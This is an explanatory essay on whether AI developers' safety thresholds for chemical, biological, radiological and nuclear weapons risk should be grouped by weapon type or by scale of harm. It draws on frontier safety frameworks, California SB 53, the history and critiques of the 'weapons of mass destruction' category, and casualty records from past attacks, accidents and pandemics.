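# Grouping AI weapons risk by weapon type or by scale of harm

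## Two ways to group weapons risk, and what a threshold needs

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish safety frameworks. These documents set out which abilities would make a new model dangerous and what the company will do when a model has them. The first appeared in late 2023. At a summit in South Korea in 2024, sixteen companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, and California has since passed a law requiring large developers to publish their frameworks. Weapons feature prominently in these frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) surveys its members' practice and lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats as the first area of consensus.

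The agents grouped under CBRN have very different effects. A radiological device, or dirty bomb, scatters radioactive material over part of a city. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission says in its *Backgrounder on Dirty Bombs* that most such devices would not release enough radiation to kill people or make them severely ill. It considers the explosive itself the greater danger to people and expects contamination to reach a few blocks or miles. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) gives a similar range and adds that nobody had ever detonated one. Most of the loss would come from evacuation, clean-up and fear. James Conca, in *Dirty bombs*, calls this disruption disproportionate to the radiological effects.

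The CBRN category also includes pathogens that spread from person to person. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) contrasts the localized effects of conventional weapons with engineered pathogens, which can replicate and spread globally, and notes how much damage COVID-19 did even though the virus was relatively mild. At worst, a dirty bomb could affect a district, while a contagious disease could affect most of the world. The possible death tolls differ by several orders of magnitude, yet a policy with a single threshold for "CBRN weapons" prescribes the same safeguards against both.

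### Sorting by agent and sorting by damage

Weapon modality is the type of agent a weapon uses: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear. Grouping by modality gives roughly the same set of weapons as the diplomatic and legal category of weapons of mass destruction (WMD), which dates from the 1940s. Usage varies for borderline weapons. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) says a dirty bomb is not a WMD and prefers "weapon of mass disruption", which is a judgement about the weapon's effects.

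The alternative is to group by harm magnitude, measured in deaths, injuries or money. Three tiers are in common use. A mass-casualty event is bounded and kills or seriously injures dozens to hundreds of thousands of people. A pandemic-class event spreads from person to person and could match or exceed COVID-19. A mass-disruption event causes few deaths but very large economic or social damage. The agent matters much less in this grouping. The defence writer Dan Kaszeta observed in European Security & Defence in 2024 that a terrorist attack with a toxic chemical and an industrial accident with one can cause the same harm, though they differ in intent and mechanism.

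The two groupings can be combined. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, suggest sorting AI risks by type of harm and then, if useful, by "domain or modality", so that deaths from biological attacks and deaths from chemical attacks get separate entries. They give practical reasons for the second split. Some domains have better data, which allows firmer estimates. Developers already test models domain by domain, and governments often keep their knowledge of different threats in different departments.

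When weapons risks are grouped by modality, a single description of the whole category can fit some of them badly. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, gives all four weapon types the same profile on seven dimensions, including a "linear" path to harm and an "internalized" reach, which Chin defines as consequences mostly confined to those directly involved. This profile fits a chemical release fairly well but an epidemic badly, because epidemics grow through feedback loops and cascading effects, which Chin lists as marks of non-linear risk.

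The limit a policy sets for each risk should also depend on how many categories it uses. Koessler and colleagues give an example from rocket launches. US rules once set a separate limit of 30 × 10⁻⁶ for each of three hazards (debris, toxic release and blast) and later replaced these with one limit of 1 × 10⁻⁴ for all three combined. The separate limits added up to 90 × 10⁻⁶, so the total barely changed. If a company split CBRN into four categories and gave each the limit that had covered all four, it would tolerate up to four times the risk.

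### What a model can do and what would follow

A capability threshold is a level of model ability that triggers stronger safeguards. For biology, the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) finds that the Forum's members use slightly different versions of the same core test: whether a model significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with other resources. The added chance of success that a model gives someone over their other tools is called uplift, and its size depends on which tools are the baseline. Some companies use the tools of a fixed past year, while others use whatever is public today. If the baseline moves, each new model can add only a little to what is already available while the total risk keeps rising, which the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep".

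A harm threshold is an amount of death, injury or loss above which an outcome counts as severe or catastrophic. In the UK's National Risk Register, an event is catastrophic if it causes more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds of economic damage. Koessler and colleagues call a harm threshold combined with a probability a risk threshold. In US aviation, for example, failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour.

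*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares OpenAI's cyberattack threshold, which describes what a model can do, with Google DeepMind's, which requires "additional expected harm at severe scale". A model can cross the first without crossing the second, so a reader who knows only that a model crossed "a threshold" does not know which kind it was.

So a policy needs a link between ability and harm. Koessler and colleagues propose to build it backwards. Decide first how much risk is acceptable, then trace the pathways by which a model's abilities could lead to harm, then find the level of ability at which the risk would pass the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold. Anterola and colleagues put the middle step into a formula for each pathway:

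expected harm per year = N × P × h

For each pathway, N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the expected harm from a success, so the expected harm per year is N × P × h. The AI model's contribution is the expected harm with the model minus the expected harm without it, summed over all pathways.

Uplift here means a change in P, though a model might also raise N or h. The dirty bomb and the pathogen differ most in h. Suppose people attempt two weapons equally often, and a model raises the chance of success by the same amount for each. If a success with one weapon does a thousand times as much harm, the model adds a thousand times as much expected harm through that weapon. A threshold set on P alone would treat the two weapons the same.

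The formula is hardest to fill in for biology, where h may be largest. Anterola and colleagues judged the evidence too thin for a quantitative limit and assigned no values to N or h. Even P is hard to estimate, because an attack has several stages and its overall chance of success is roughly the product of the chances at each stage. A model that removes a knowledge barrier may therefore change the overall chance little while practical barriers remain.

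Some policies state a harm threshold but don't apply it to specific risks. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives the company's framework 0% for a fully quantitative risk tolerance, because the framework doesn't use this threshold as a limit for any specific risk or assign a probability to any specific risk.

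California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) ties weapon type and scale of harm together more tightly, by including both in its definition of "catastrophic risk". Amendments merged the bill's definition of "dangerous capabilities" into that definition, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The enacted text, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires developers to describe how they define thresholds for capabilities that could pose such a risk. Developers choose the capabilities, but the statute specifies the harm as more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident. For weapons, it also requires that the model gave expert-level help with a CBRN weapon.

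### Weapon types against tiers of harm

The grid below plots weapon type against scale of harm, with a generic example wherever a weapon type can plausibly produce that tier of harm. Biological weapons take up two rows.

| Weapon type | Mass-casualty event | Pandemic-class event | Mass-disruption event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | A toxic release in a crowded place | None | A contaminated transport hub that stays shut for months |
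| Biological: toxins and non-transmissible agents | Serious illness among those exposed to a single release | None | Offices that stay closed through a long clean-up |
| Biological: transmissible agents | An outbreak that health services contain | A disease that spreads between people worldwide | An epidemic in livestock or crops |
| Radiological | Marginal: deaths from the explosion itself | None | A business district that residents and firms must leave |
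| Nuclear | A detonation in a city | None | A high-altitude burst that damages power grids |

Toxins (poisons from living things) and agents that do not spread between people harm only those who come into contact with them. Their effects are more like those of chemical weapons than those of a contagious virus, although lawyers and developers classify them as biological. Transmissible agents span all three columns. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) quotes a warning about human pandemics and "similar pandemic-like events in animals, plants or the environment", and a disease of cattle or wheat could ruin an industry without killing anyone. A threshold for "biological weapons" therefore covers everything from a limited poisoning to a global pandemic.

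The weapons in the radiological and nuclear rows have little in common beyond radiation. The NRC says a nuclear explosion is millions of times more powerful than a dirty bomb and could spread radiation over thousands of square miles.

Harm tiers have the opposite problem. Every weapon type has an entry in the mass-casualty column, though the radiological one is marginal, so a developer who knows only that a model must not enable mass-casualty events does not know whether to test its knowledge of chemistry, biology or nuclear physics. The pandemic-class column is the exception because it has only one entry. There, the two groupings cover nearly the same risk, provided that the grouping by weapon type separates transmissible agents from the rest.

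The three tiers are named for different things, so they do not form a single scale from disruption up to pandemics. "Mass-casualty" refers to a number of victims, "pandemic-class" to both a scale and a mechanism, transmission, and "mass-disruption" to a kind of loss. A pandemic of a mild virus could be both pandemic-class and mass-disruption. A large nuclear war belongs to none of the tiers, because its deaths could far exceed the mass-casualty tier's upper limit of hundreds of thousands, but it does not involve transmission from person to person.

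There is also no obvious way to rank a dirty bomb that causes billions of dollars in damage and kills nobody against a chemical attack that kills dozens and damages little. Ranking them requires a dollar value per casualty. A definition that sets both a casualty threshold and a damage threshold implies such a value, whether or not its drafters intended it. Dividing SB 53's damage figure by its casualty figure gives $20 million per casualty.

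### Five tests for a grouping

To be useful for setting thresholds, a grouping should rest on something a developer can measure before release. It should also match safeguards to the stakes, leave no dangerous gaps, tolerate uncertainty about outcomes, and let outsiders check the result. These requirements conflict with one another, and a grouping can meet one well and another badly.

A threshold first has to be measurable, because it must work before anyone has used the model. This favours thresholds based on capabilities, since Koessler and colleagues consider model evaluation results significantly less uncertain than risk estimates. The advantage is smaller than it looked in 2024. In explaining a revision of its framework, Anthropic (2026) wrote that pre-set capability levels had turned out "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the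 company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished.

Grouping weapons risk by scale of harm helps match safeguards to the stakes. Safeguards cost money and block legitimate users, so the strictest ones belong where the damage would be greatest. Koessler and colleagues point out that thresholds in common units, such as expected deaths, can be set at the same level for different dangers, whereas capability thresholds drawn up separately may unintentionally allow more risk in one domain than in another.

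A framework has a gap when a danger fits none of its categories. Anterola and colleagues describe one from April 2026, also in cyber. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a corporate network from start to finish in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in two of ten. GPT-5.5 crossed an OpenAI threshold, which triggered safeguards. Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, so any precautions the company took for the stronger model were outside that policy. A list of weapon types can have such gaps, and so can a set of harm tiers, as the nuclear war example suggests.

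Thresholds also differ in how much they depend on outcomes that nobody can know precisely. Past attacks are few, and harm may have a fat tail, a distribution in which rare, very large events contribute much of the total, so an average drawn from ordinary years can be badly misleading. A coarse threshold may still be usable when the estimates are too uncertain for a fine one. The cyber estimate by Anterola and colleagues starts from about $500 billion of worldwide damage a year, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Their conclusion that open public access to the most advanced models exceeds a $1 billion reference level held throughout that interval. The result for access limited to vetted users was less secure. It was below the reference level at the central estimate but within a factor of two of it near the top of the interval.

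Outside checking matters because companies choose their own thresholds and often run their own private tests. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends making a threshold specific enough that several evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict on a model. "Significant uplift" fails that standard unless someone specifies how much is significant, and so does "catastrophic" without a figure. Under SB 53, when California's Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions of covered models and developers, it must aim for definitions that are simple to apply and that parties other than the developer can verify. The law does not hold developers' own capability thresholds to that standard, although it does require developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk.

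## Arguments over the category of weapons of mass destruction

The name "weapons of mass destruction" refers to an amount of harm, but most official definitions list types of weapon. Critics have objected to this mismatch since the 1990s. Some of their arguments apply to AI thresholds with little change, while others depend on the category's original purpose of mainly prohibiting weapons.

### From a Christmas address to a UN definition

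In 1937 the Archbishop of Canterbury warned in a Christmas address against "all the new weapons of mass destruction", but didn't specify which weapons he meant. It is one of the first recorded uses of the phrase. Feltes (2021), in *Weapons of Mass Destruction*, reports that researchers have read the address as a response to that year's bombing of civilians in Spain and Asia, which would make ordinary bombs the first weapons given that name. Seth Carus, who surveyed the term's history for the US National Defense University, points out that the archbishop was also worried about chemical warfare.

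The phrase entered diplomacy in November 1945, when the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada called on countries to give up atomic weapons and "all other major weapons adaptable to mass destruction". They did not list these other weapons, so any major weapon capable of mass destruction would qualify.

The UN Commission for Conventional Armaments defined weapons of mass destruction in 1948. Enemark (2011), in *Farewell to WMD*, explains that the commission needed a definition because it wanted to confine its work to conventional weapons. The first part of the definition names "atomic explosive weapons, radioactive material weapons, lethal chemical and biological weapons". The second part adds any future weapon with "characteristics comparable in destructive effect" to the atomic bomb or the other weapons named.

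The definition therefore classified listed weapons by type and new weapons by their effects. A lethal chemical weapon qualified however few people it might kill. The test for new weapons was also looser than it appears, because they only had to match the effects of something on the list, which ranged from the atomic bomb down to poison gas. The list also included radioactive material weapons, although the NRC now says that a dirty bomb is not a WMD.

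Enemark finds that until about the 1991 Gulf War, the term "weapons of mass destruction" (WMD) almost always meant nuclear weapons alone. When President Kennedy spoke of "weapons of sudden mass destruction" during the Cuban missile crisis, he meant missiles that could carry nuclear warheads. By 1989 President George H. W. Bush seems to have meant mainly chemical weapons. President Clinton's 1998 National Security Strategy used "WMD" 31 times.

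### Rival definitions

Carus's 2006 survey found more than forty definitions of weapons of mass destruction (WMD). Nearly all fell into five families, which Enemark sets out. The narrowest covers nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Adding radiological weapons gives CBRN, and adding high explosives gives CBRNE. A fourth, broader family also includes other means of massive disruption, such as cyberattacks. The fifth covers weapons of any type that cause massive destruction or kill large numbers of people. Definitions of WMD therefore already differed over whether to group weapons by type or by scale of harm.

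The US Department of Defense has used a definition that combines a list of weapon types with a test of harm. Franklin (2019), in *The Interagency’s “WMD” Terminology Problem*, quotes it as covering CBRN weapons "capable of a high order of destruction or causing mass casualties". Feltes, following the international relations scholar Michelle Bentley, sees a loophole in how this definition applies to the treaties that ban WMD from orbit and the seabed, because the United States could argue that a low-yield nuclear weapon is too small to count. That would be hard to argue, since both treaties name nuclear weapons separately. The Outer Space Treaty, for example, bans "nuclear weapons or any other kinds of weapons of mass destruction". The loophole would still exist for a small chemical or biological device.

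The Central Intelligence Agency also considered the scale of harm. In the glossary of its 2004 report on Iraq's weapons, which Enemark quotes, it excluded single chemical or biological artillery rounds from the category of weapons of mass destruction because they could do only limited damage.

American criminal law sets no minimum number of victims or amount of damage for a weapon of mass destruction. Section 2332a of the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* title makes it a crime to use such a weapon, or to threaten, attempt or conspire to use one. The penalty is up to life in prison, or death if somebody dies. The definition covers weapons that rely on toxic chemicals, on biological agents and toxins, or on dangerous levels of radiation. It also covers any "destructive device", a term from firearms law that, in the official text on govinfo, includes any explosive bomb, grenade or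 mine, and any rocket with more than four ounces of propellant. The numbers in the definition describe only munitions. A separate offence, in the *Radiological dispersal devices* section, covers weapons that release radiation "at a level dangerous to human life" and also sets no minimum number of victims.

Prosecutors have made full use of this breadth. Enemark's examples include Timothy McVeigh, who attacked Oklahoma City with a truck bomb in 1995; Richard Reid, who tried to set off a bomb in his shoe; and defendants who detonated pipe bombs. Congress removed chemical weapons from the offence in 1998, when they got their own statute, and restored them in 2004, so for six years the offence covered pipe bombs but not nerve gas.

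Feltes gives the best reason for including explosives. They account for more than half of the attacks in the Global Terrorism Database, against about 0.2 percent for CBRN weapons, so a category without them misses most of what terrorists do. But he also objects that the category then runs from a nuclear bomb to a device with little more than firework powder in it. The same four weapons come out differently under three of these definitions:

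| Definition | Pipe bomb | Single chemical artillery shell | Dirty bomb | Low-yield nuclear weapon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN commission, 1948 | No | Yes, if lethal | Yes | Yes |
| US criminal code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| US Department of Defense | No | Only if it could cause mass casualties or great destruction | Only if it could cause mass casualties or great destruction | Arguable |

### The case against the category

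In *Dismantling the Concept Of 'Weapons of Mass Destruction'* (1998), the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky objected to grouping chemical and biological weapons with nuclear weapons. He wrote that chemical weapons are many orders of magnitude less lethal than nuclear weapons of the same weight. Biological weapons might come close to nuclear ones in lethality, but nobody had demonstrated it. He thought it misleading to count chemical weapons as WMD and suggested calling them "weapons of terror" instead.

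He added that some of these weapons are easier to defend against than others. His example is the German bombing of Britain, where the defenders shot down about one attacking aircraft in ten. That was enough for London to survive, because after ten sorties only about a third of the attacking force was left (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). The same defence would have been useless against large thermonuclear warheads, since one that got through would have destroyed most of the city. Masks, protective clothing and some vaccines protect against chemical and biological weapons, though how much is hard to know in advance.

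John Mueller and Karl Mueller object to the word "mass". Enemark cites their article on threat assessment, *The Methodology of Mass Destruction* (2000), for figures from the First World War. Only 2 to 3 percent of the soldiers gassed on the Western Front died, while wounds from conventional weapons were up to twelve times as likely to kill. On average, each gas death took more than a ton of gas. Their earlier essay, *Sanctions of mass destruction* (1999), argued that economic sanctions may have contributed to more deaths after the Cold War than all WMD in history. If "mass" means many deaths, the category includes weapons that have killed few people and omits a policy that may have killed many. The argument is strong against exaggerated accounts of the past but weaker as a guide to the future, because a short record of mostly small events is little evidence of the worst that a weapon could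 do.

Enemark would reserve the term "mass destruction" for nuclear weapons, which destroy on that scale whenever they work. He calls mass destruction "a potential but unlikely property" of biological weapons. He considers chemical weapons closer to conventional ones, and notes that wartime firebombing killed tens of thousands of people in single cities. In *The Real Weapon of Mass Destruction*, Mærli (2003) also reserves the term for nuclear weapons, though he insists that he does not want to play down biological or chemical weapons.

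The 2003 invasion of Iraq turned the argument towards policy. In *The End of “WMD”*, Cirincione (2005) announced that the Carnegie Endowment's long-running series of books on proliferation would no longer use the term "weapons of mass destruction". He wrote that before the war the term had merged the possible danger that Iraq still had shells filled with anthrax with the highly unlikely danger that it had nuclear bombs. In the formula N × P × h, this amounts to taking the probability from anthrax and the harm from nuclear bombs.

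Enemark documents how officials did this. In September 2002 the British government claimed that Iraq could deploy some chemical or biological weapons within 45 minutes. The next month President George W. Bush warned that final proof could come as "a mushroom cloud". Enemark believes that the invasion would have been harder to justify, and less likely, if officials had described each threat accurately. That effect on the decision is much harder to establish than the confusion of the evidence, because nobody can test it and the two governments might have found other grounds for war.

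Forecasts about the whole category have a similar flaw. In 2008 a US congressional commission judged it "more likely than not" that terrorists would use a WMD somewhere in the world by the end of 2013. Most of the probability in such a forecast comes from the weapons that are easiest to use, but readers are likely to picture the most destructive ones.

Panofsky was more worried about a legal contradiction. Treaties forbid states to possess biological and chemical weapons, yet five states may lawfully keep nuclear weapons, the most destructive of the three. A state that has given up chemical and biological weapons can't answer a chemical or biological attack in kind. It has to threaten conventional or nuclear retaliation, and calling all three types WMD makes a nuclear response look proportionate. During the Gulf War, US Secretary of State James Baker threatened to use "all possible means"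 if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons, and many took this to include nuclear weapons. Panofsky argued that such threats raise the status of the lesser weapons to "poor man's nuclear weapons" and contradict the American commitment to reduce the role of nuclear weapons. Mærli feared that they also lower the threshold for using nuclear weapons.

Grouping these weapons under one label also affects bargaining. Enemark reports that in 2004 Syria's president offered to give up chemical and biological weapons only if Israel gave up its nuclear arsenal. Nuclear-armed states would see that as a poor trade, but the shared label made it sound fair.

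Enemark's remaining objection is that the category encourages the same countermeasures for different problems. Under the Proliferation Security Initiative, which the United States announced in 2003, states intercept shipments of "WMD and related materials". Interception suits nuclear materials, which are rare and can be tracked by governments, but it works badly for biological weapons because their spread depends mostly on what individual scientists know and do. Enemark also points out that the specialist military units that train for all WMD attacks are useful mainly after a chemical one. Doctors and nurses would be the first to respond to an unannounced biological attack, and their speed would depend on how soon they noticed unusual illnesses.

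### The case for keeping it

Carus's count of definitions is useful to the critics, but he did not join them. He thought it "probably no longer possible" to abandon the term, partly because several arms control treaties use it. In his view, the negotiators of the space and seabed treaties had the 1948 definition in mind, so the term has a precise meaning in those treaties. Enemark replies that the 1948 wording is deliberately vague and that the treaties would be clearer if they said "nuclear, biological, and chemical weapons". That wording would be clearer, but it would leave out radiological weapons and the clause on future weapons, the only part of the definition that could cover something not yet invented.

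The moral defence of the category groups these weapons by how they kill rather than by how many people they kill. The laws of war forbid deliberate attacks on civilians. The philosopher Tony Coady, whom Enemark quotes, argues that conventional bombing can respect this rule, even though it often hasn't, whereas a WMD seems made to break it. Carnegie Council's *The Rise and Fall and Rise of Chemical Weapons* makes the related point that chemical weapons "maim civilians indiscriminately". On this view, the category is sound but "mass destruction" is a poor name for it.

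Defenders of the taboo also have reason to fear that if analysts rank chemical weapons as a minor threat, their use may come to seem a minor offence. Mattox (2020), in *The Moral Status of Chemical Weapons*, describes how quickly disgust faded in the First World War, as both sides moved from hating these weapons to tolerating and then embracing them. A more recent example is *Erase the Red Line* by Mueller (2013), one of the critics, which is subtitled "Why We Shouldn't Care About Syria's Chemical Weapons". Mueller traces the idea that gas is worse than bullets to British propaganda during the First World War and notes that gas caused less than one percent of battle deaths in that war.

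Enemark argues that correcting the figures on scale should not weaken the taboo against poisoning and infection, because people object to the manner of death. Cirincione likewise wrote that dropping the term "weapons of mass destruction" would not slow the destruction of Russian and American chemical stockpiles "for one minute". This reasoning is logically sound, since a less destructive weapon can be just as wrong. But Mueller gets from low death tolls to indifference in a few steps in his essay, and a government that wants to avoid an obligation could do the same.

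Feltes notes that military-grade nuclear, biological and chemical weapons all call for decontamination and extensive protective gear, so the category also has some practical use for planners. This justifies shared equipment and training more than a shared estimate of the threat. Malcolm Davis and Colin Gray, strategists whom Enemark cites, defend the category on grounds of deterrence. They argue that if law-abiding states did not treat the three types as equivalent, they could answer a chemical or biological attack only with conventional weapons. Panofsky would accept that consequence, at least for the United States, because he thought its conventional forces were strong enough.

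### Replacing the list with a measure of effect

Feltes agrees with critics that the list is too varied, and adds that the weapons within each type also vary too much. As a compromise, he would limit the term WMD to military-grade CBRN weapons capable of mass destruction. He admits that someone would then have to decide how much destruction counts as "mass", and that governments can skew that decision to suit themselves.

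Two attempts to define terrorist weapons by their effects left it unclear which weapons qualify. In 2000, Robert Bunker proposed "weapons of mass disruption" for weapons that damage the bonds of a society more than its people or buildings. Feltes finds no clear boundary for how much disruption is enough. William Yengst's 2008 definition of "weapons of mass effect" is more exact. Yengst scores a weapon on seven criteria, including casualties, economic loss, the area devastated and the length of any shutdown, and requires a total above 41 points. But the scores depend heavily on judgement. A 2010 workshop that used the concept counted the attempted assassination of Margaret Thatcher as a mass-effect attack, alongside the attacks of September 11.

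Feltes prefers to rate each terrorist weapon separately, by its impact and by how likely it is that terrorists could get and use it. He counts psychological and economic damage as part of the impact, and thinks a frightening label can add to this damage. After German police stopped a plot involving the toxin ricin in Cologne in 2018, a newspaper headline gave a potential death toll of 13,500. The security official behind that number had calculated it for ideal laboratory conditions, and put the likely toll of the actual device in the low hundreds. In London in 2006, police acting on false intelligence about a chemical or radiological device raided two homes and shot an innocent resident. Feltes partly blames the WMD label for the overreaction, although stress and bad intelligence would explain much of it without the label.

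### From banning weapons to scaling safeguards

A treaty that bans a weapon needs a boundary that states can't easily dispute, and a list of weapon types provides one. It matters little how many people a particular nerve-gas shell would kill, because the parties have agreed that nobody should have it. A list that is somewhat too long does little harm in a treaty but more in an AI policy, because each entry there can trigger safeguards that also block legitimate users.

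Cirincione's point about Iraq applies almost unchanged to AI. A developer could find that a model helps with chemical weapons, announce a "CBRN" risk, and leave the public to imagine a pandemic. Conversely, a finding that a model gives little help with nuclear weapons could make the whole category look safe. Reporting findings separately for each weapon type prevents both errors.

Panofsky's London example is relevant to how strong safeguards need to be. A safeguard that stops nine in ten attempts to misuse a model may be acceptable if each successful attempt would injure a few dozen people, but not if a single one could start a pandemic.

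The critics' ranking of the weapons is harder to apply to AI. They put nuclear weapons first largely because they were thinking of states. Panofsky himself thought nuclear terrorism unlikely without a state sponsor, and called chemical and especially biological weapons "a clear danger" in the hands of terrorists. A threshold for people with limited expertise has to account for that difference in P as well as the size of h. Some of the critics' confidence about biology also now looks misplaced. Cirincione wrote in 2005 that prompt inoculation and quarantine could limit the number of victims, but COVID-19 later spread across the world despite quarantines. Enemark relied partly on the practical difficulty of using biological weapons, and uplift tests are meant to measure whether AI models reduce such difficulties.

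The arguments about deterrence mostly do not apply to AI developers, because developers do not threaten anyone with retaliation. The legal contradiction also mostly does not apply, because a company can refuse to help with a nuclear weapon even though some governments may lawfully own one.

The taboo still matters, but it doesn't have to set the threshold for the strictest safeguards. If a company reserved those safeguards for pandemic-class harm and said nothing else, users might conclude that it tolerated help with smaller attacks. It can avoid this by refusing help with every CBRN weapon, whatever the likely death toll, and using the scale of harm to decide how much effort to put into making the refusal hard to evade. This follows Enemark's distinction between the manner of harm, which is the basis for the refusal, and its scale. Feltes's case for shared equipment also has a parallel here,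 since the same monitoring and access limits can cover several weapon types even when each has its own tests.

The 1948 clause on future weapons shows one way to cover weapons that a fixed list omits. A threshold policy could add a similar clause, but it would need a better standard. The UN commission required effects "comparable" to those of weapons whose effects differ by orders of magnitude, so two evaluators could apply the clause to the same new weapon and reach opposite conclusions.

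## What past attacks, accidents and outbreaks did

Most chemical and biological attacks have killed few people, and critics of the WMD category relied heavily on this. But chemical releases have killed thousands of people at a time, and natural epidemics, the best available evidence of what a contagious agent can do, have killed millions. Casualty counts for the same event can differ several times over, depending on who counted and what they considered an injury.

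### Chemical releases

In March 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo attacked the Tokyo subway with the nerve agent sarin. Tucker's *Toxic Terror* gives a dozen deaths and more than a thousand injuries. Later deaths have brought the toll to 14. The number of injuries depends on how injury is defined. The Global Terrorism Database (GTD), a public record of attacks since 1970, lists 5,500, which is close to the number of people who went to hospital, many of them with mild symptoms or none. *Terrorism-Related Attacks in East Asia from 1970 through 2020* uses the same database and finds 1,123 deaths and 9,061 injuries from 779 attacks in the region. The Tokyo attack accounts for about 61 percent of those injuries but about 1 percent of the deaths.

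The Tokyo chemical terrorist attack killed far fewer than 50 people, which is SB 53's threshold for deaths and serious injuries combined. Whether the attack would count as a catastrophe under the law therefore depends on how many of the injured were seriously hurt.

Iraqi aircraft attacked the Kurdish town of Halabja with chemical weapons in March 1988. The blogger Neuroskeptic, in *WMDs vs MDD*, puts the deaths at perhaps 5,000, and other published estimates start at about 3,200. Even the low estimate is more than 200 times the death toll of the Tokyo attack. Both attacks used chemical weapons, but Iraq had aircraft, munitions and time that the cult in Tokyo lacked. Neuroskeptic points out that an advanced air force spent several hours attacking people who had no defence.

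An industrial leak can do as much harm as a military attack. In December 1984, toxic gas escaped from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. The state government confirmed 3,787 deaths, later official figures passed 5,000, and some campaigners estimate more than 15,000. In a 2006 affidavit, the Indian government reported 558,125 injuries, about 3,900 of them severe and permanent. Counting all injuries instead of only the severe ones would make the measured harm more than a hundred times larger.

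### From anthrax letters to pandemics

Someone posted letters containing anthrax to American news organizations and senators in the autumn of 2001. Five people died and 17 others fell ill, according to US health authorities. The public response was disproportionate to the number of casualties. Thirteen years later, the federal biodefence budget was nearly eleven times as large as at the time of the attacks.

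A single source of anthrax can kill more people than the letters did, even though the disease does not normally spread from person to person. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk, and a team led by the biologist Matthew Meselson later documented at least 66 deaths.

Contagious diseases have killed far more people. Estimates of deaths in the 1918 influenza pandemic range from about 17 million to 100 million, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a figure of at least 50 million. Governments have reported just over 7 million COVID-19 deaths to the World Health Organization (WHO). The WHO estimated 14.9 million excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal years, for 2020 and 2021 alone. Excess deaths include people who died of the disease without being tested and people who died because hospitals were full, so they reflect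 the whole harm of a pandemic more closely than reported deaths do.

Neither pandemic was an attack. The closest wartime precedent is Japan's use of biological agents in China during the Second World War, when its army contaminated more than a thousand village wells. Historians' estimates of the deaths vary widely, but are at least in the thousands. The non-state attack that made the most people ill was in Oregon in 1984, when members of a religious cult infected 751 people with salmonella. The cult had chosen the agent to incapacitate people, and nobody died.

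### Radiation and nuclear explosions

The usual comparison for a dirty bomb is a 1987 accident in Goiânia, Brazil, in which residents handled material from a discarded medical radiation source without knowing what it was. Four people died. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the authorities checked about 112,000 people and found contamination on 249 of them. This fits the description of radiological weapons as more disruptive than deadly. Reactor accidents and radiotherapy errors have killed more people, but neither is much like a device that scatters radioactive material in a city.

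The atomic bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 are the only nuclear weapons used in war. The cities estimate that about 140,000 people in Hiroshima and a little over 70,000 in Nagasaki had died by the end of that year. Early American estimates were about half as high. The deaths were hard to count because people had moved during the war, records were destroyed, and radiation killed some victims weeks later. Even the lowest estimate for Nagasaki, about 40,000, is at least eight times the usual estimates for the chemical attack on Halabja.

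### How the databases count attacks

Famous cases are a biased sample because people remember them for their size. Incident databases also include attacks that did little harm. The two most useful here both come from START, a terrorism research consortium at the University of Maryland.

START's *Global Terrorism Database Codebook* (2021) describes a collection of more than 200,000 attacks. The database includes only intentional acts by non-state attackers that involve violence or the threat of it, so it excludes Halabja, Hiroshima and Bhopal. Plots count only once the attackers are on their way. Attacks at separate places count separately, so four truck bombs exploding across a city are four incidents. The records for 1993 were lost before START took over the data. Our World in Data's *Terrorism deaths* (2023) notes that the death count includes attackers as well as victims.

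Its categories are types of weapon, and "biological" again covers both toxins and contagious pathogens. A chemical weapon delivered by an explosive counts as chemical.

*Terrorism-Related Chemical, Biological, Radiation, and Nuclear Attacks* (Tin, Granholm and colleagues, 2021) found 390 CBRN attacks in the Global Terrorism Database from 1970 to 2018, leaving out ambiguous events. The 347 chemical attacks caused 921 deaths and 13,361 injuries. The 31 biological attacks caused nine deaths and 806 injuries. The 12 radiological attacks harmed nobody, and there were no nuclear attacks.

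START's other database, Profiles of Incidents involving CBRN and Non-State Actors (POICN), held 517 events from 1990 to 2017 when *Pick Your POICN* introduced it to researchers. POICN also includes plots, attempts to acquire an agent, and even "proto-plots", such as the discovery of a weapons manual, according to Breiger (2016) and a National Academies report, *Chemical Terrorism* (2024). Breiger explains that because the evidence for many of these events is weak, START rates the reliability of the sources and does not treat inclusion as proof that an event happened.

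Whether a database includes plots or only completed attacks makes a large difference. The National Academies count about 400 chemical incidents in POICN from 1990 to 2020, and only about half involved actual use. Sarin appears in 20 incidents but was used in only four. Counting every entry as an attack would greatly overestimate how often people use these weapons. The unsuccessful plots are still useful for estimating N, the number of attempts in a year, since a database of completed attacks leaves them out.

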